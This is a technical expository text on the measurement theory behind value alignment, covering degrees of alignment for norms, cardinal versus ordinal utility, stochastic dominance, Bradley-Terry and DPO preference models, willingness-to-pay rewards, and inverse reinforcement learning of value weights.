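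Roberts gives the example of a pollution index that divides each pollutant's mass by its limit and adds up the results. The index treats five pollutants at 20 per cent of their limits as equivalent to one at 100 per cent. But a pollutant at 100 per cent of its limit has known harmful effects, while five at low levels may do no harm. Some pollutants also interact. Sulphur oxides are more harmful when particles are present, so the benefit of reducing either one depends on the level of the other. Adding their separate contributions therefore gives the wrong total, however accurate the individual measurements are.

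Weights also have to belong to the units of the satisfaction scores. Suppose the analyst changes the scale of one value from u to au + b, with a greater than 0, and divides its weight w by a. The contribution of that value becomes

(w/a)(au + b) = wu + wb/a.

The extra term wb/a is the same for every option, so it cannot affect the ranking or any difference between totals. She can do this for each value separately. If she doesn't adjust w, the change of unit changes how much the value counts, as it did for the driver choosing between two routes.

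When all these conditions hold, the totals form an interval scale. The equal weights in the table of three options might have come from a resident who said that the two swings, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 9, mattered equally to her. The council could then say that B's lead over A, 0.08, is about a tenth of A's lead over C. It still could not say that B is 11 per cent better than A, because the zero at C is arbitrary.

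## Averaging over outcomes to get a degree of alignment

Weighted totals like these require the analyst to know how far each option will satisfy each value, but the town's consultant usually doesn't. A lower speed limit may calm traffic on the main street, or it may push impatient drivers into the side streets, and the effects build up over several years. Researchers in multiagent systems handle this uncertainty by listing or simulating the ways events could unfold under a norm, then averaging over them. Even when only one value is at stake, averaging requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank.

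### Scoring a norm by the changes it allows

Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, set out a definition of alignment that they first presented in 2019 and that much later work builds on. They describe the world as a set of states, with actions that cause transitions between them. A norm changes these transitions. Without taxes, for example, payday takes a worker with savings of x to a state in which she has x plus her salary. With a 20 per cent tax, the same action leaves her with x plus 0.8 of her salary.

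For each pair of states s and s′, a person has a preference Prf(s, s′) between -1 and 1 with respect to a given value. It is positive if she prefers s′ to s, negative if she prefers s, and 0 if she likes them equally. A larger number means a stronger preference. A *path* is a chain of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended. The degree of alignment of a norm with the value is the mean preference over all transitions in all paths that are possible under the norm:

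degree = (sum of Prf(s, s′) over every transition of every path) / (total number of transitions).

Suppose the main street can be dangerous, moderate or safe, and is now moderate. Under the lower speed limit, it might become safe and stay safe, which a resident scores as 0.6 and then 0. Or it might become dangerous and then return to moderate, which she scores as -0.4 and then 0.4. The four scores add up to 0.6, so the degree of alignment is their average, 0.6/4 = 0.15.

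If a state can recur, there are infinitely many paths, so Sierra and colleagues propose averaging over a random sample of paths, each with the same number of transitions. They also define the *relative alignment* of two norms as the first norm's degree of alignment minus the second's.

### When the preference numbers are differences

The degree has a simple interpretation if each preference is a difference in satisfaction. Let u(s) be how far state s satisfies the value, and let Prf(s, s′) = u(s′) − u(s). Along a path from s0 to sn, the intermediate states cancel:

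[u(s1) − u(s0)] + [u(s2) − u(s1)] + … + [u(sn) − u(sn−1)] = u(sn) − u(s0).

The resident's numbers fit this pattern if u is 0 for a dangerous street, 0.4 for a moderate one and 1 for a safe one. Her first path ends 0.6 above its starting value and her second ends at the same value it started at, so the sum is again 0.6.

If u is on an interval scale, its differences form a ratio scale, so the sign of a degree, the order of the norms and the ratios between their degrees all stay the same when the zero or unit changes. The consultant can therefore say that one norm is twice as well aligned with safety as another, if she means that it brings twice the average improvement from the present state. The ratio depends on that starting point. If two norms lead to satisfactions of 0.8 and 0.6, the first brings twice as much improvement as the second when the present state is 0.4, but three times as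 much when it is 0.5.

The range from -1 to 1 is harder to interpret. Every preference is sure to stay within it only if the best and worst states are at most 1 apart on u. A path of ten transitions can then gain at most 1 in total, so its mean cannot exceed 0.1. A degree of 0.08 over ten steps would look like near-indifference but be close to the best possible result. Recording events every six months instead of every year would halve the degree without changing anything in the street.

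In an example from Sierra and colleagues, two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma ten times. In each round, both players earn 6 if they both cooperate and 3 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 9 and the other earns nothing. Sierra and colleagues interpret equality in four ways. In one of them, inequality is the gap between the players' total earnings divided by the larger total, and each game is scored by how much inequality falls. The example compares no tax, a tax of one third on all earnings, and an incremental tax that takes 3 from earnings of 6 and 5 from earnings of 9.

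Suppose both players start with nothing, which counts as perfect equality, and one always cooperates while the other defects in exactly half the games. Without tax they end with 30 and 75, an inequality of 45/75 = 0.6, so the degree is -0.06. The one-third tax leaves them with 20 and 50, which gives the same degree because the measure depends only on proportions. The incremental tax leaves them with 15 and 35, an inequality of 0.57 and a degree of about -0.057. Sierra and colleagues found the same order when they simulated 20,000 paths with the second player playing at random, with the incremental tax first and the other two tied.

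Because the intermediate states cancel, a path that passes through a disaster gets the same score as a path without one if both have the same start, end and length. A rule that made the street dangerous for nine years and restored it in the tenth would have a degree of alignment of 0. A council that cares about the injuries in those nine years should add up satisfaction over the years instead of the changes in satisfaction.

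With several values, the unit of each u matters too. Sierra and colleagues note that consequentialism, the view that outcomes determine what is right, "eventually commits to commensurable values", meaning values that can be measured against each other, though not to any particular way of combining them. The arithmetic mean is one of the ways they suggest. Giving every value the range from -1 to 1 makes the mean count a change from -1 to 1 in quiet as much as the same change in safety, but it doesn't make the values commensurable.

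### When the steps do not add up

The definition lets a person assign any number between -1 and 1 to each pair of states. Suppose a resident gives 0.8 to the change from dangerous to moderate and 0.7 to the change from moderate to safe. If these are differences in satisfaction, the change from dangerous to safe must be 1.5, which is outside the range. Dividing all her numbers by 1.5 would solve the problem, but only if she agrees that the change from dangerous to safe is worth as much as the two smaller changes together.

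If she keeps her answers of 0.8, 0.7 and 1, no function u fits them, and the degree of alignment depends on how the street becomes safe. A street that becomes safe over two steps scores (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. A street that becomes safe in the first step and stays safe scores (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, although it reaches the same state sooner.

This can happen with formulas as well as with people's answers. In another reading of equality that Sierra and colleagues consider, a player cares only about personal gain, and a rise in total earnings from x to x′ scores (x′ − x)/x′. A player who starts with 3 and earns 3, then 6, scores 0.5 both times, for a mean of 0.5. If the player earns 6 first and then 3, the scores are 0.67 and 0.25, for a mean of 0.46. If players could also lose money, and each change were divided by the larger of the two totals, the scores of someone who went from 10 to 20 to 40 and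 back to 10 would add up to 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the degree would be positive even though the player ended with the same total.

The designer can repair the formula here by using the difference between the logarithms of x′ and x. The score depends only on the ratio of x′ to x, so this difference ranks the steps in the same order, and unlike the score, it adds up across steps. However, it has no upper limit and is undefined for a player with nothing.

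Caldini (2020), in *On the notion of measurable utility on a connected and separable topological space*, gives general conditions under which comparisons between changes can be written as differences in u. Besides a complete and transitive ranking of the changes, the main condition is *crossover*. If having x instead of y is worth as much as having z instead of w, then having x instead of z is worth as much as having y instead of w. The ranking of changes must also be continuous and agree with the ranking of states, and the set of states must have no gaps. Caldini traces the idea to a 1926 paper by Ragnar Frisch.

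Analysts often rely on such differences without checking that they exist. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), Smith objects that people build additive models all the time without mentioning strength of preference. Dyer agrees, but replies that anyone who scores each attribute separately, without explicit trade-offs, implicitly assumes it. Averaging preferences over transitions requires a similar assumption if the average is supposed to measure improvement.

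### Counting transitions or counting paths

Barez and Torr (2023), in *Measuring Value Alignment*, adapt the definition to Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. They acknowledge that preferences might not be additive and call additive preferences a simplification. Their formula also averages in a different order. It first takes the mean preference within each path and then the mean of those means:

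degree = (1 / number of paths) × (sum over paths of the path's mean preference).

Suppose a norm allows two paths, one with a single step of +0.6 and the other with three steps of -0.2. Under the first definition, the four steps sum to 0, so the degree is 0. Under the second, the path means are 0.6 and -0.2, so the degree is 0.2. The choice of definition can reverse a ranking. Another norm under which every step is +0.1 has a degree of 0.1 by either definition, so it ranks higher than this norm under the first definition and lower under the second.

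If the preferences are differences in satisfaction, one path gains 0.6 and the other loses 0.6. The second formula gives 0.2 only because the loss is spread over three steps, so it counts a third as much as the gain. If the loss were recorded as a single step, both formulas would give 0. The second formula is reasonable if the council cares about the average rate of change on each path, but it is a poor guide to whether people end up better off. The formulas agree when all paths have the same length, as in the sampling method of Sierra and colleagues.

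Neither formula takes account of how likely each path is. If the consultant distinguishes three ways in which drivers might slow down and only one in which they might ignore the limit, slowing down gets three quarters of the weight when all these paths are equally long. Merging the three descriptions would cut its weight to one half. Both papers describe equal weights as a simplification and suggest using probabilities where they are available. With correct probabilities, a fixed start and paths of l transitions, the degree for additive preferences becomes

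degree = [expected u(end) − u(start)] / l,

where the expected value is the mean weighted by probability. Ranking norms by degree is then the same as ranking them by the expected satisfaction of the final state.

### Why an expected value needs more than ranks

Suppose the consultant knows only that a safe street is better than a moderate one, which is better than a dangerous one. One norm would certainly keep the street moderate. Another would make it safe or dangerous with equal probability. Each row of the table assigns the three states numbers that preserve this order.

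| Codes for dangerous, moderate, safe | Moderate for certain | Even chance of the extremes | Degree of the risky norm over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 10 | 1 | 5 | +4 |
| 0, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 | 1 | -0.5 |

The choice of codes determines whether the risky norm ties, wins or loses, and it also changes the sign of the norm's degree of alignment. Dividing each row by its largest code would scale the numbers to between -1 and 1 but not change their signs. With an ordinal u, we therefore cannot tell from the data even whether the risky norm promotes or demotes safety.

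The same gap appears in more recent work on learning values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose driver weighed efficiency against sustainability, treat two numerical functions as equivalent if they rank all the alternatives in the same order. That is enough for choosing between routes on a road network where each choice has a known result. But the agents in their general model maximise an *expected* total, and two functions that rank all certain outcomes the same way can lead to different actions when outcomes are uncertain.

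Their model also computes the alignment of a route as the sum of a reward for each step. If routes differ in length, the choice of zero for the reward can also change their ranking. Three steps at -1 total -3, and five steps at -0.5 total -2.5, so the longer route scores higher. Subtracting 1 from every reward changes the totals to -6 and -7.5, and the shorter route then scores higher. Time and fuel have a natural zero, which rules out such a shift, but a rating of how fair each step is usually would not have one.

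### Two kinds of cardinal utility

Economists faced the same difficulty in the early twentieth century. As the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, the *ordinalists* argued that utility is not a numerical quantity, which left a rational person with no numbers to average. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey pointed out that choices under uncertainty reveal more about a person's utilities than just their order. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler version of the idea in 1944.

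Their method uses choices between gambles. The consultant assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then asks a resident to choose between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble between the other two. The consultant raises the chance of the best outcome until the resident has no preference. If that happens at 70 per cent, the utility of the middle outcome is 0.7, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.

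This works for all gambles if the resident's preferences meet certain conditions. She must be able to rank any two gambles, and her ranking must be transitive. For any outcome she ranks between two others, there must be some probability at which she is indifferent between getting it for certain and a gamble on the other two. Her preferences must also satisfy *independence*, meaning that if she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed with a third in the same proportion. (This is a condition on probabilities, unlike the independence of attributes in conjoint measurement.) She then always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) explains that economists call this utility cardinal because only its zero and unit are arbitrary. People's choices do not always fit the theory, and *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory*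 (Fishburn, 1988) discusses challenges such as framing effects and preference cycles.

Utilities derived from choices between gambles need not measure strength of preference. Suppose three outcomes prevent 0, 5 and 10 injuries a year. A resident judges the improvement from 0 to 5 to be as large as that from 5 to 10, so the outcomes get 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale of strength of preference. But she dislikes risk, so her choices between gambles give utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1. Both scales are cardinal, and she has answered both sets of questions consistently.

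Rule A would prevent 5 injuries for certain, while rule B has a 60 per cent chance of preventing 10 and a 40 per cent chance of preventing none. A scores 0.5 on the first scale and 0.7 on the second, while B scores 0.6 on both. Two cardinal scales for the same person can therefore rank the rules differently, so it is not enough to describe the data behind an average as "cardinal".

Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that von Neumann and Morgenstern denied that the cardinal nature of their utility had any normative significance. The statistician Leonard Savage later warned against confusing it with the older notion of utility without risk. According to *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, a key assumption for the two scales to agree is that the difference in preference between two actions, given one state of the world, does not depend on consequences they share in other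 states. For instance, how much better rule A would be than rule B in a dry year should not depend on a result they would share in a wet year. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *‘Cardinal Utility’ and Risky Choice*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the scales to be identical apart from their zero and unit. People may not meet such conditions, and *Empirical and theoretical relationships between value and utility functions* reports differences in behaviour between the two.

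Sierra and colleagues' definition requires both kinds of information. They describe Prf as how much a person prefers one state to another, which suggests strength of preference. But if the average is meant to pick the norm that this person would choose under uncertainty, the differences must be differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. A consultant who wants to respect residents' attitudes to risk should therefore ask them about gambles. If she asks only about the size of improvements, she implicitly assumes that residents would accept any gamble that is fair in those terms. Some policymakers may want to make that assumption, for example because the town makes many small decisions whose risks tend to even out, but it is a further judgment that the residents have not made.

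### Comparing risky norms from ranks alone

Ranks are still enough to settle some choices under uncertainty. Risky norms can be compared by stochastic dominance, which was used earlier to check differences between survey groups, with probabilities now replacing the shares of respondents. This approach follows naturally from describing values as partial orders. *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) argues that value-based assessments need not presuppose a numerical scale and may yield only a partial ordering of scenarios.

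Let u1, u2 and u3 be any increasing codes for the dangerous, moderate and safe states. The expected value of a norm can be written as

u1 + (u2 − u1) × P(at least moderate) + (u3 − u2) × P(safe).

Both gaps between codes are positive under every increasing code. So if one norm is at least as likely as another to reach "at least moderate" and at least as likely to reach "safe", its expected value is at least as high under every such code. If it is also strictly more likely to reach one of these levels, its expected value is strictly higher.

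Suppose one norm leads to a dangerous, moderate or safe street with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and its rival has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first norm has a 0.8 chance of at least a moderate street, compared with 0.7 for its rival, and a 0.3 chance of a safe one, compared with 0.2. It therefore has the higher average under any codes that give higher numbers to better states. Both kinds of cardinal utility do this, so the consultant doesn't have to choose between them to rank these two norms.

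The norms in the table of codes fail this test. Keeping the street moderate gives a higher chance of at least a moderate street (1 against 0.5) but a lower chance of a safe one (0 against 0.5). Whenever the two comparisons conflict, either norm can have the higher average, depending on the codes, because a large enough gap between two adjacent codes favours the norm that is more likely to reach the upper level or better.

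A single question about a gamble can extend the method. Suppose a resident would rather have a moderate street for certain than an even chance of the extremes. Her utility gap from dangerous to moderate, g1, must then be larger than her gap from moderate to safe, g2. Let D1 be one norm's lead in the probability of at least a moderate street and D2 its lead in the probability of a safe one. Its lead in expected utility is

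g1D1 + g2D2 = (g1 − g2)D1 + g2(D1 + D2).

The partial-sum test also applies here, with ranked gaps in place of ranked weights. The norm has at least as high an expected utility as the alternative if D1 and D1 + D2 are both at least 0. For example, one norm might have probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and another 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Neither dominates, since D1 is 0.2 and D2 is -0.2. But D1 + D2 is 0, so this resident must prefer the first norm if she maximises expected utility, even though nobody has measured how much larger her first gap is.

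### Searching for the best-aligned norms

Later researchers have used degrees of alignment as targets for optimisation. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, search for the best tax system in a simulated society of 200 people, ten of whom try to evade taxes. The system sets the probability of catching an evader, the fine, and the tax rate and share of the proceeds for each wealth quintile. They depart from the original definition by scoring only the final state of each path, and they average these scores over 500 simulated paths of ten transitions. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, generalise this approach by defining the alignment of a norm system as the expected score, between -1 and 1, of the state it leads to.

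If preferences are additive and all paths have the same start and length, this changes the zero and unit of the score but not the order of the norm systems. A score of 0 now means a neutral state instead of no change. For equality, the score is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1. A Gini index of 0.5 therefore counts as neutral, although nothing in the example shows that a society at that level neither promotes nor opposes equality.

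The best system for equality scored 0.95 on equality, and the best system for fairness, measured by how many evaders ended up in the poorest fifth, scored 0.60 on equality. These scores correspond to average Gini indices of 0.025 and 0.20, so by that measure inequality is eight times as high under the second system. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the scores that the second system achieves about 63 per cent as much equality as the first.

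Differences between these scores are more informative. Montes and Sierra divide the credit for an improvement among the norms using the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that averages how much each norm adds to every combination of the others. For equality, the tax rates receive 0.50, the redistribution rule 0.03, the chance of catching evaders 0.07 and the fine 0.01, for a total of 0.61. Initial wealth is uniformly distributed between 0 and 100, which gives a Gini index of about one third and a score of 0.33. The score then rises to 0.95, an increase of 0.62, which matches the total apart from rounding and sampling error. Each share is an average of differences, so the arbitrary zero cancels out. If the score is on an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that the tax rates account for about four fifths of the improvement.

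The Gini index may not measure worth on an interval scale. Averaging it treats a fall from 0.6 to 0.5 as exactly as valuable as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Someone who cares more about the first fall could rank two tax systems differently from the average if the systems' results vary from run to run. The researchers could check this by testing whether one system's simulated results stochastically dominate the other's. If they do, that system has the better average under every score that falls as the Gini index rises.

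Comparing alignment with different values is harder. In the 2021 paper, Montes and Sierra say this requires a fixed scale. A fixed scale isn't enough, because two scales can have the same endpoints even if 0.95 on equality is not worth as much as 0.95 on fairness. In 2022 they also combine the two values by multiplying their scores, and they make the product negative when both scores are negative so that two failures don't count as a success. Their best system for this combination scores 0.66. But if equality is at -0.5, improving fairness from 0.2 to 0.8 lowers the product from -0.1 to -0.4. Any product of scores depends on where each scale puts its zero, and here the choice of range set both zeros.

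An alternative is to keep the values separate. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) treats the search for norms as a problem with several objectives and optimises all the values simultaneously, whether or not they are compatible. This kind of approach can compare norm systems by dominance across values, without specifying how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. But any objective that is an expected value still needs its own cardinal scale.

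*Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) judges the actions that a norm regulates, so it doesn't need to forecast outcomes. For each value, it rates from -1 to 1 how praiseworthy it is to perform an action and how praiseworthy it is to skip it. A duty to perform the action promotes the value by half the difference between the two ratings. In the paper's example, a duty to clear litter from one's own path promotes civility by 0.4 and timeliness by -0.5, while a duty to clear all visible litter promotes them by 0.5 and -1. Civility ranks above timeliness, and the paper's formula converts that ranking into multipliers of 2 and 1, so the narrower duty scores higher, at 0.3 to 0. With multipliers of 6 and 1, which express the same ranking, the wider duty would score higher, at 2.0 to 1.9.

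## Estimating strength of preference from choices

Averaging over outcomes requires strengths of preference, but people find these harder to state than which of two options they prefer. A single choice gives only an order. If researchers repeat the question or ask many people, however, the answers usually vary, and statistical models of choice can use this variation to estimate distances. The more consistently people choose one option over another, the further apart the models place the two on the estimated scale. AI developers use these models to train systems on human judgments, and similar models can help researchers infer how much weight someone gives each value.

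### How choice rates become distances

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option's value to a person fluctuates from one judgment to the next, and that she picks whichever option is worth more to her at that moment. If the value of x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]),

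where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The *Bradley-Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, gives each option a single number r and uses a slightly different curve:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(x) − r(y)]).

Rearranging this gives r(x) − r(y) = ln[P/(1 − P)]. If residents choose the lower speed limit over the traffic ban 75 per cent of the time, the difference in r between the two is ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.1.

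These distances have to add up. If residents also choose the ban over no change 75 per cent of the time, the speed limit must be 2.2 ahead of no change, and residents should choose it over no change 90 per cent of the time. If they do so only 80 per cent of the time, the model does not fit these options. The consultant can therefore test the model, much as she could test whether two steps in importance add up to the step that spans them.

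Adding the same constant to every r leaves every choice rate unchanged, so the zero is arbitrary. The unit depends on the noise in people's answers, since a difference of 1 means a choice rate of 73 per cent. If a resident is tired and picks her preferred plan 75 per cent of the time instead of 90, the estimated difference falls from 2.2 to 1.1, although she cares about the plans as much as before.

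Like best-worst scores, both models assume that choices are noisier when options are closer in value. If someone always chooses the same option from each pair, the estimated distances are infinite and only the order can be estimated. Choices can also be inconsistent for reasons other than closeness in value. Nearly all residents would choose a street plan with one extra bench over an otherwise identical plan, so the models would place the two far apart even though the bench adds little value. Residents might split evenly between a safer plan and a fairer one because the two are hard to compare, although much depends on the choice. Choice rates measure how reliably people can tell which option is better, which is often a poor guide to how much better it is.

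The estimated distances also depend on the shape of the curve that relates distance to choice rate. Under Bradley-Terry, a choice rate of 99 per cent implies a distance 4.2 times as large as a rate of 75 per cent. Under Thurstone's model with equal variances, it is 3.4 times as large. The two models are hard to tell apart at moderate rates. If one value is chosen over a second 75 per cent of the time, and the second over a third at the same rate, Bradley-Terry predicts that the first will be chosen over the third 90 per cent of the time, and Thurstone's model predicts 91 per cent.

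### Why comparisons may not identify the best language model

Developers often train language models by showing people two responses to the same prompt and asking which is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, they fit a reward r to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, then train the language model to produce responses with a high average reward. A related method, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses the Bradley-Terry formula without a separate reward model.

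Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that receives only the order of responses to each prompt can always select the most preferred language model. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts, and the first model is better on one prompt while the second is better on the other. Two developers could agree about which response to each prompt is better but prefer different models because they disagree about which prompt matters more. Both would supply the same comparisons, so any such method would select the same model for both, and one developer would get the model they prefer less.

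In Whitfill and Slocum's example, model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100. Model B responds slightly better on two other prompts, and each improvement is worth 0.2. B wins two of the three comparisons, but A is better overall by 100 to 0.4. Such conflicts also arise in practice. When they tracked 100 test examples during a DPO run, 27 per cent ended with a higher loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, even though the average loss fell.

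The theorem concerns comparisons without noise, so it doesn't by itself rule out estimating distances from choice rates. Whitfill and Slocum raise two other objections to doing this. First, people would almost always choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over one with it, and accurate health advice over dangerous advice, so Bradley-Terry would treat the two improvements as equally large. Second, preference datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair of responses, which gives no choice rate for that pair. A reward model can estimate one by pooling similar pairs, but this doesn't solve the first problem, because more data would only confirm that both rates are close to 100 per cent.

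### Using willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum instead ask for *willingness to pay*, the largest amount someone would spend to get the better response rather than the worse one. They then fit the reward to minimise the squared error between r(better) − r(worse) and the stated amount. They prove that, under their assumptions and with enough data to cover every prompt and pair of responses, maximising this reward selects the most preferred model.

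Five labellers made more than 25,000 such judgments in total, using prompts and responses from two existing datasets. They reported that stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing. One of the highest amounts was for replacing a spreadsheet error message with a proper answer about data structures, and one of the lowest was for a slightly more formal explanation of the term "nuclear family".

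A model trained on the amounts people were willing to pay predicted held-out amounts with 55.92 per cent lower squared error than a model trained on choices with Bradley-Terry. This shows that the amounts follow a pattern that a model can learn and that Bradley-Terry does not recover. But the comparison scores both models against willingness to pay, so it can't show that willingness to pay measures importance correctly.

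Whitfill and Slocum also point out that the amounts don't follow the logistic distribution that they say Bradley-Terry implies. This is weaker evidence, because the logistic curve describes noise in judging a single pair, while the spread of amounts across a dataset also depends on which pairs it contains.

The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model she preferred overall. Across 401 cases, training on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model 90.3 per cent of the time, compared with 83.3 per cent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, training on the amounts favoured the preferred model 91.7 per cent of the time, and DPO 33.3 per cent. This suggests that people's stated amounts add up to something close to their overall preferences, at least over three prompts.

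In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied exact differences in place of the human. Training on these differences gave a mean reward 50 per cent higher than training on their signs alone. This simulation leaves out the noise in human answers, so it shows the value of perfect cardinal data. The third experiment fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on the real judgments.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on willingness to pay |
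|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as rated by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, improvements of substance only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, improvements of style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The two methods get about the same number of comparisons right, but training on the amounts does better on important comparisons and worse on style. The second row favours this method by design, because it weights the test by the quantity the method learned to predict. The third and fourth rows are more independent because they rely on an AI model's assessments of importance and substance. The size of the advantage depends on how far the model can move from its starting point during training. The figures in the second row were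 47.2 and 75.6 per cent with one alternative setting, and 22.8 and 28.2 per cent with another.

### What has to be true of the prices

Willingness to pay measures strength of preference only if each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however many she has already spent. Whitfill and Slocum assume this, which is to say that utility is *quasi-linear* in money. Suppose a labeller has $100 and her utility is the natural logarithm of the money she has. She would pay $9.52 for an improvement worth 0.1 on that scale and $63.21 for one worth 1.0. The second improvement is worth ten times as much to her, but she would pay only 6.6 times as much for it. If both improvements were worth a hundredth as much, she would pay about 10 cents and $1, a ratio of almost exactly ten. The assumption is therefore reasonable for small sums but less so for grave errors, which motivated the method.

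A language model's responses are partly random, so comparing average rewards also means ranking gambles. Prices can serve as rewards for this purpose only if differences in price match differences in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Under quasi-linearity, this means that people are risk-neutral over dollars. Someone who would pay a great deal to avoid a small chance of disaster may not be risk-neutral.

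The labellers also only stated what they would pay and never had to pay it. Whitfill and Slocum cite experimental economics for the view that stated and real payments are not very different. If people overstate every amount by the same factor, the ranking of models doesn't change. It can change if they overstate some kinds of improvement more than others, for example because they can say they would pay a lot for safety without having to do so. Labellers made some judgments without using money, by giving a reference improvement the value 1 and judging others relative to it. The final dataset includes both kinds of answer.

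To put labellers on a common scale, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They justify this with a theorem that multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the ranking of models unchanged. The theorem is true of one person's rewards, but it doesn't cover multiplying several people's rewards by *different* constants and then combining them. Suppose one labeller states amounts of $1 and $3 and another states $10 and $30. Their standard deviations are 1 and 10, so after division both have amounts of 1 and 3. This is right if the second labeller merely assigns more imaginary money to equally serious errors, but wrong if her prompts happened to involve more serious errors. Each item in the training data came from a single labeller, so we cannot tell from the amounts alone which explanation is correct. On a small set that the researchers used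 to check consistency, agreement between labellers was about 67 per cent.

### Inferring weights from what someone does

Choices can also reveal how someone weighs several values against each other. In the paper with the driver who weighs efficiency against sustainability, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues first learn a satisfaction function for each value. They then use *inverse reinforcement learning* to infer a person's weights from her behaviour. The algorithm adjusts the weights until a simulated person with those weights behaves like the real one.

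A single choice reveals little about weights. The motorway was 0.3 worse than the city route on efficiency and 0.8 better on sustainability. If the driver takes the motorway, 0.8w(sustainability) must be at least 0.3w(efficiency), so efficiency can be at most about 2.7 times as important in these units. Her actual ratio of 2 fits this, but so would a ratio of 1, or no concern for efficiency. More choices can narrow the range if they trade efficiency against sustainability at different rates.

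Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested their method on two simulations, so the agents' true weights are known. In one, firefighters balance professionalism against proximity, which here means saving lives at all costs. In the other, drivers cross part of Shanghai's road network.

| Simulated agent | True weights | Learned weights | Preferences predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (professionalism, proximity) | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.201, 0.800 | 99.5% |
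| Driver (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |
| Driver (same values) | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.541, 0.318, 0.141 | 97.8% |

For the firefighters, the learned weights are almost exact. The first driver gives no weight to sustainability and considers efficiency twice as important as comfort, but the learned weights assign 0.148 to sustainability and make efficiency only 1.1 times as important as comfort. The learned weights still produce the same routes as the driver's own weights, apart from ties. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that fast roads also save fuel, so a driver who cares about time behaves much like one who cares about fuel.

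The firefighters choose at random, with higher probabilities for actions that lead to more reward, so their choice rates give information about distances, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The algorithm assumes the same kind of randomness, which makes accurate recovery easier. The drivers always take the best route, so their choices only set limits on the weights. In both simulations, the algorithm was given the agents' complete decision rules, which a researcher watching real people would have to estimate from examples.

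Wrong weights can lead to wrong predictions when conditions change, even if they work for predicting routes on the same roads. Suppose a new type of road is equally comfortable, saves 4 units of fuel and takes 1 extra unit of time. The first driver would refuse it, since her true weights give it a score of -0.67. The learned weights give it 4 × 0.148 − 0.447 = 0.145, so they predict that she would take it. The council would also be wrong to treat the learned fuel weight of 0.148 as evidence that she cares about sustainability.

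### When researchers learn the satisfaction functions too

The weights are harder to identify when we must also learn how far each route satisfies each value, because changing a value's weight can offset a change in its unit. Let w1 and w2 be the weights and R1 and R2 the satisfaction functions. If both weights are 0.5, tripling R1 and dividing w1 by 3 leaves every total unchanged. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 then gives 0.25 and 0.75. The choices would be the same, but the second value would appear three times as important as the first. Choices determine only the products w1R1 and w2R2, up to a common factor, so we need other information to set the unit of each value.

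In the paper on individual drivers and firefighters, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fix the units with graded comparisons. An expert gives a number between 0 and 1 for how much better one route satisfies a value than another. They put this number into the Bradley-Terry formula as a degree of preference instead of a choice rate, so 0.75 always means a difference of 1.1. They prove that with enough linked comparisons, the learned function matches the true one on the compared routes except for a constant. Their simulations calculated the grades from the true functions, so 0.75 meant the same amount of every value. Real experts may not use "much safer" and "much more comfortable" for equal amounts. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest approximating the grades with ratings on a numbered scale, but this would treat every step as the same size.

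In their 2026 paper with Vamplew, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use less information, asking only which of two courses of action is better, or whether they are equal, for each value and overall. From these answers, their algorithm learns satisfaction functions for the whole society, sorts people into groups and learns weights for each group. They tested it on 15 simulated firefighters and 28 simulated drivers. The learned groups reproduced 96.8 per cent of the firefighters' overall preferences and 90.8 per cent of the drivers'. For single values, the lowest figure was 74.8 per cent, for the drivers' preferences about comfort. These figures are the shares of pairs ranked correctly, so they do not show whether the distances or weights are correct.

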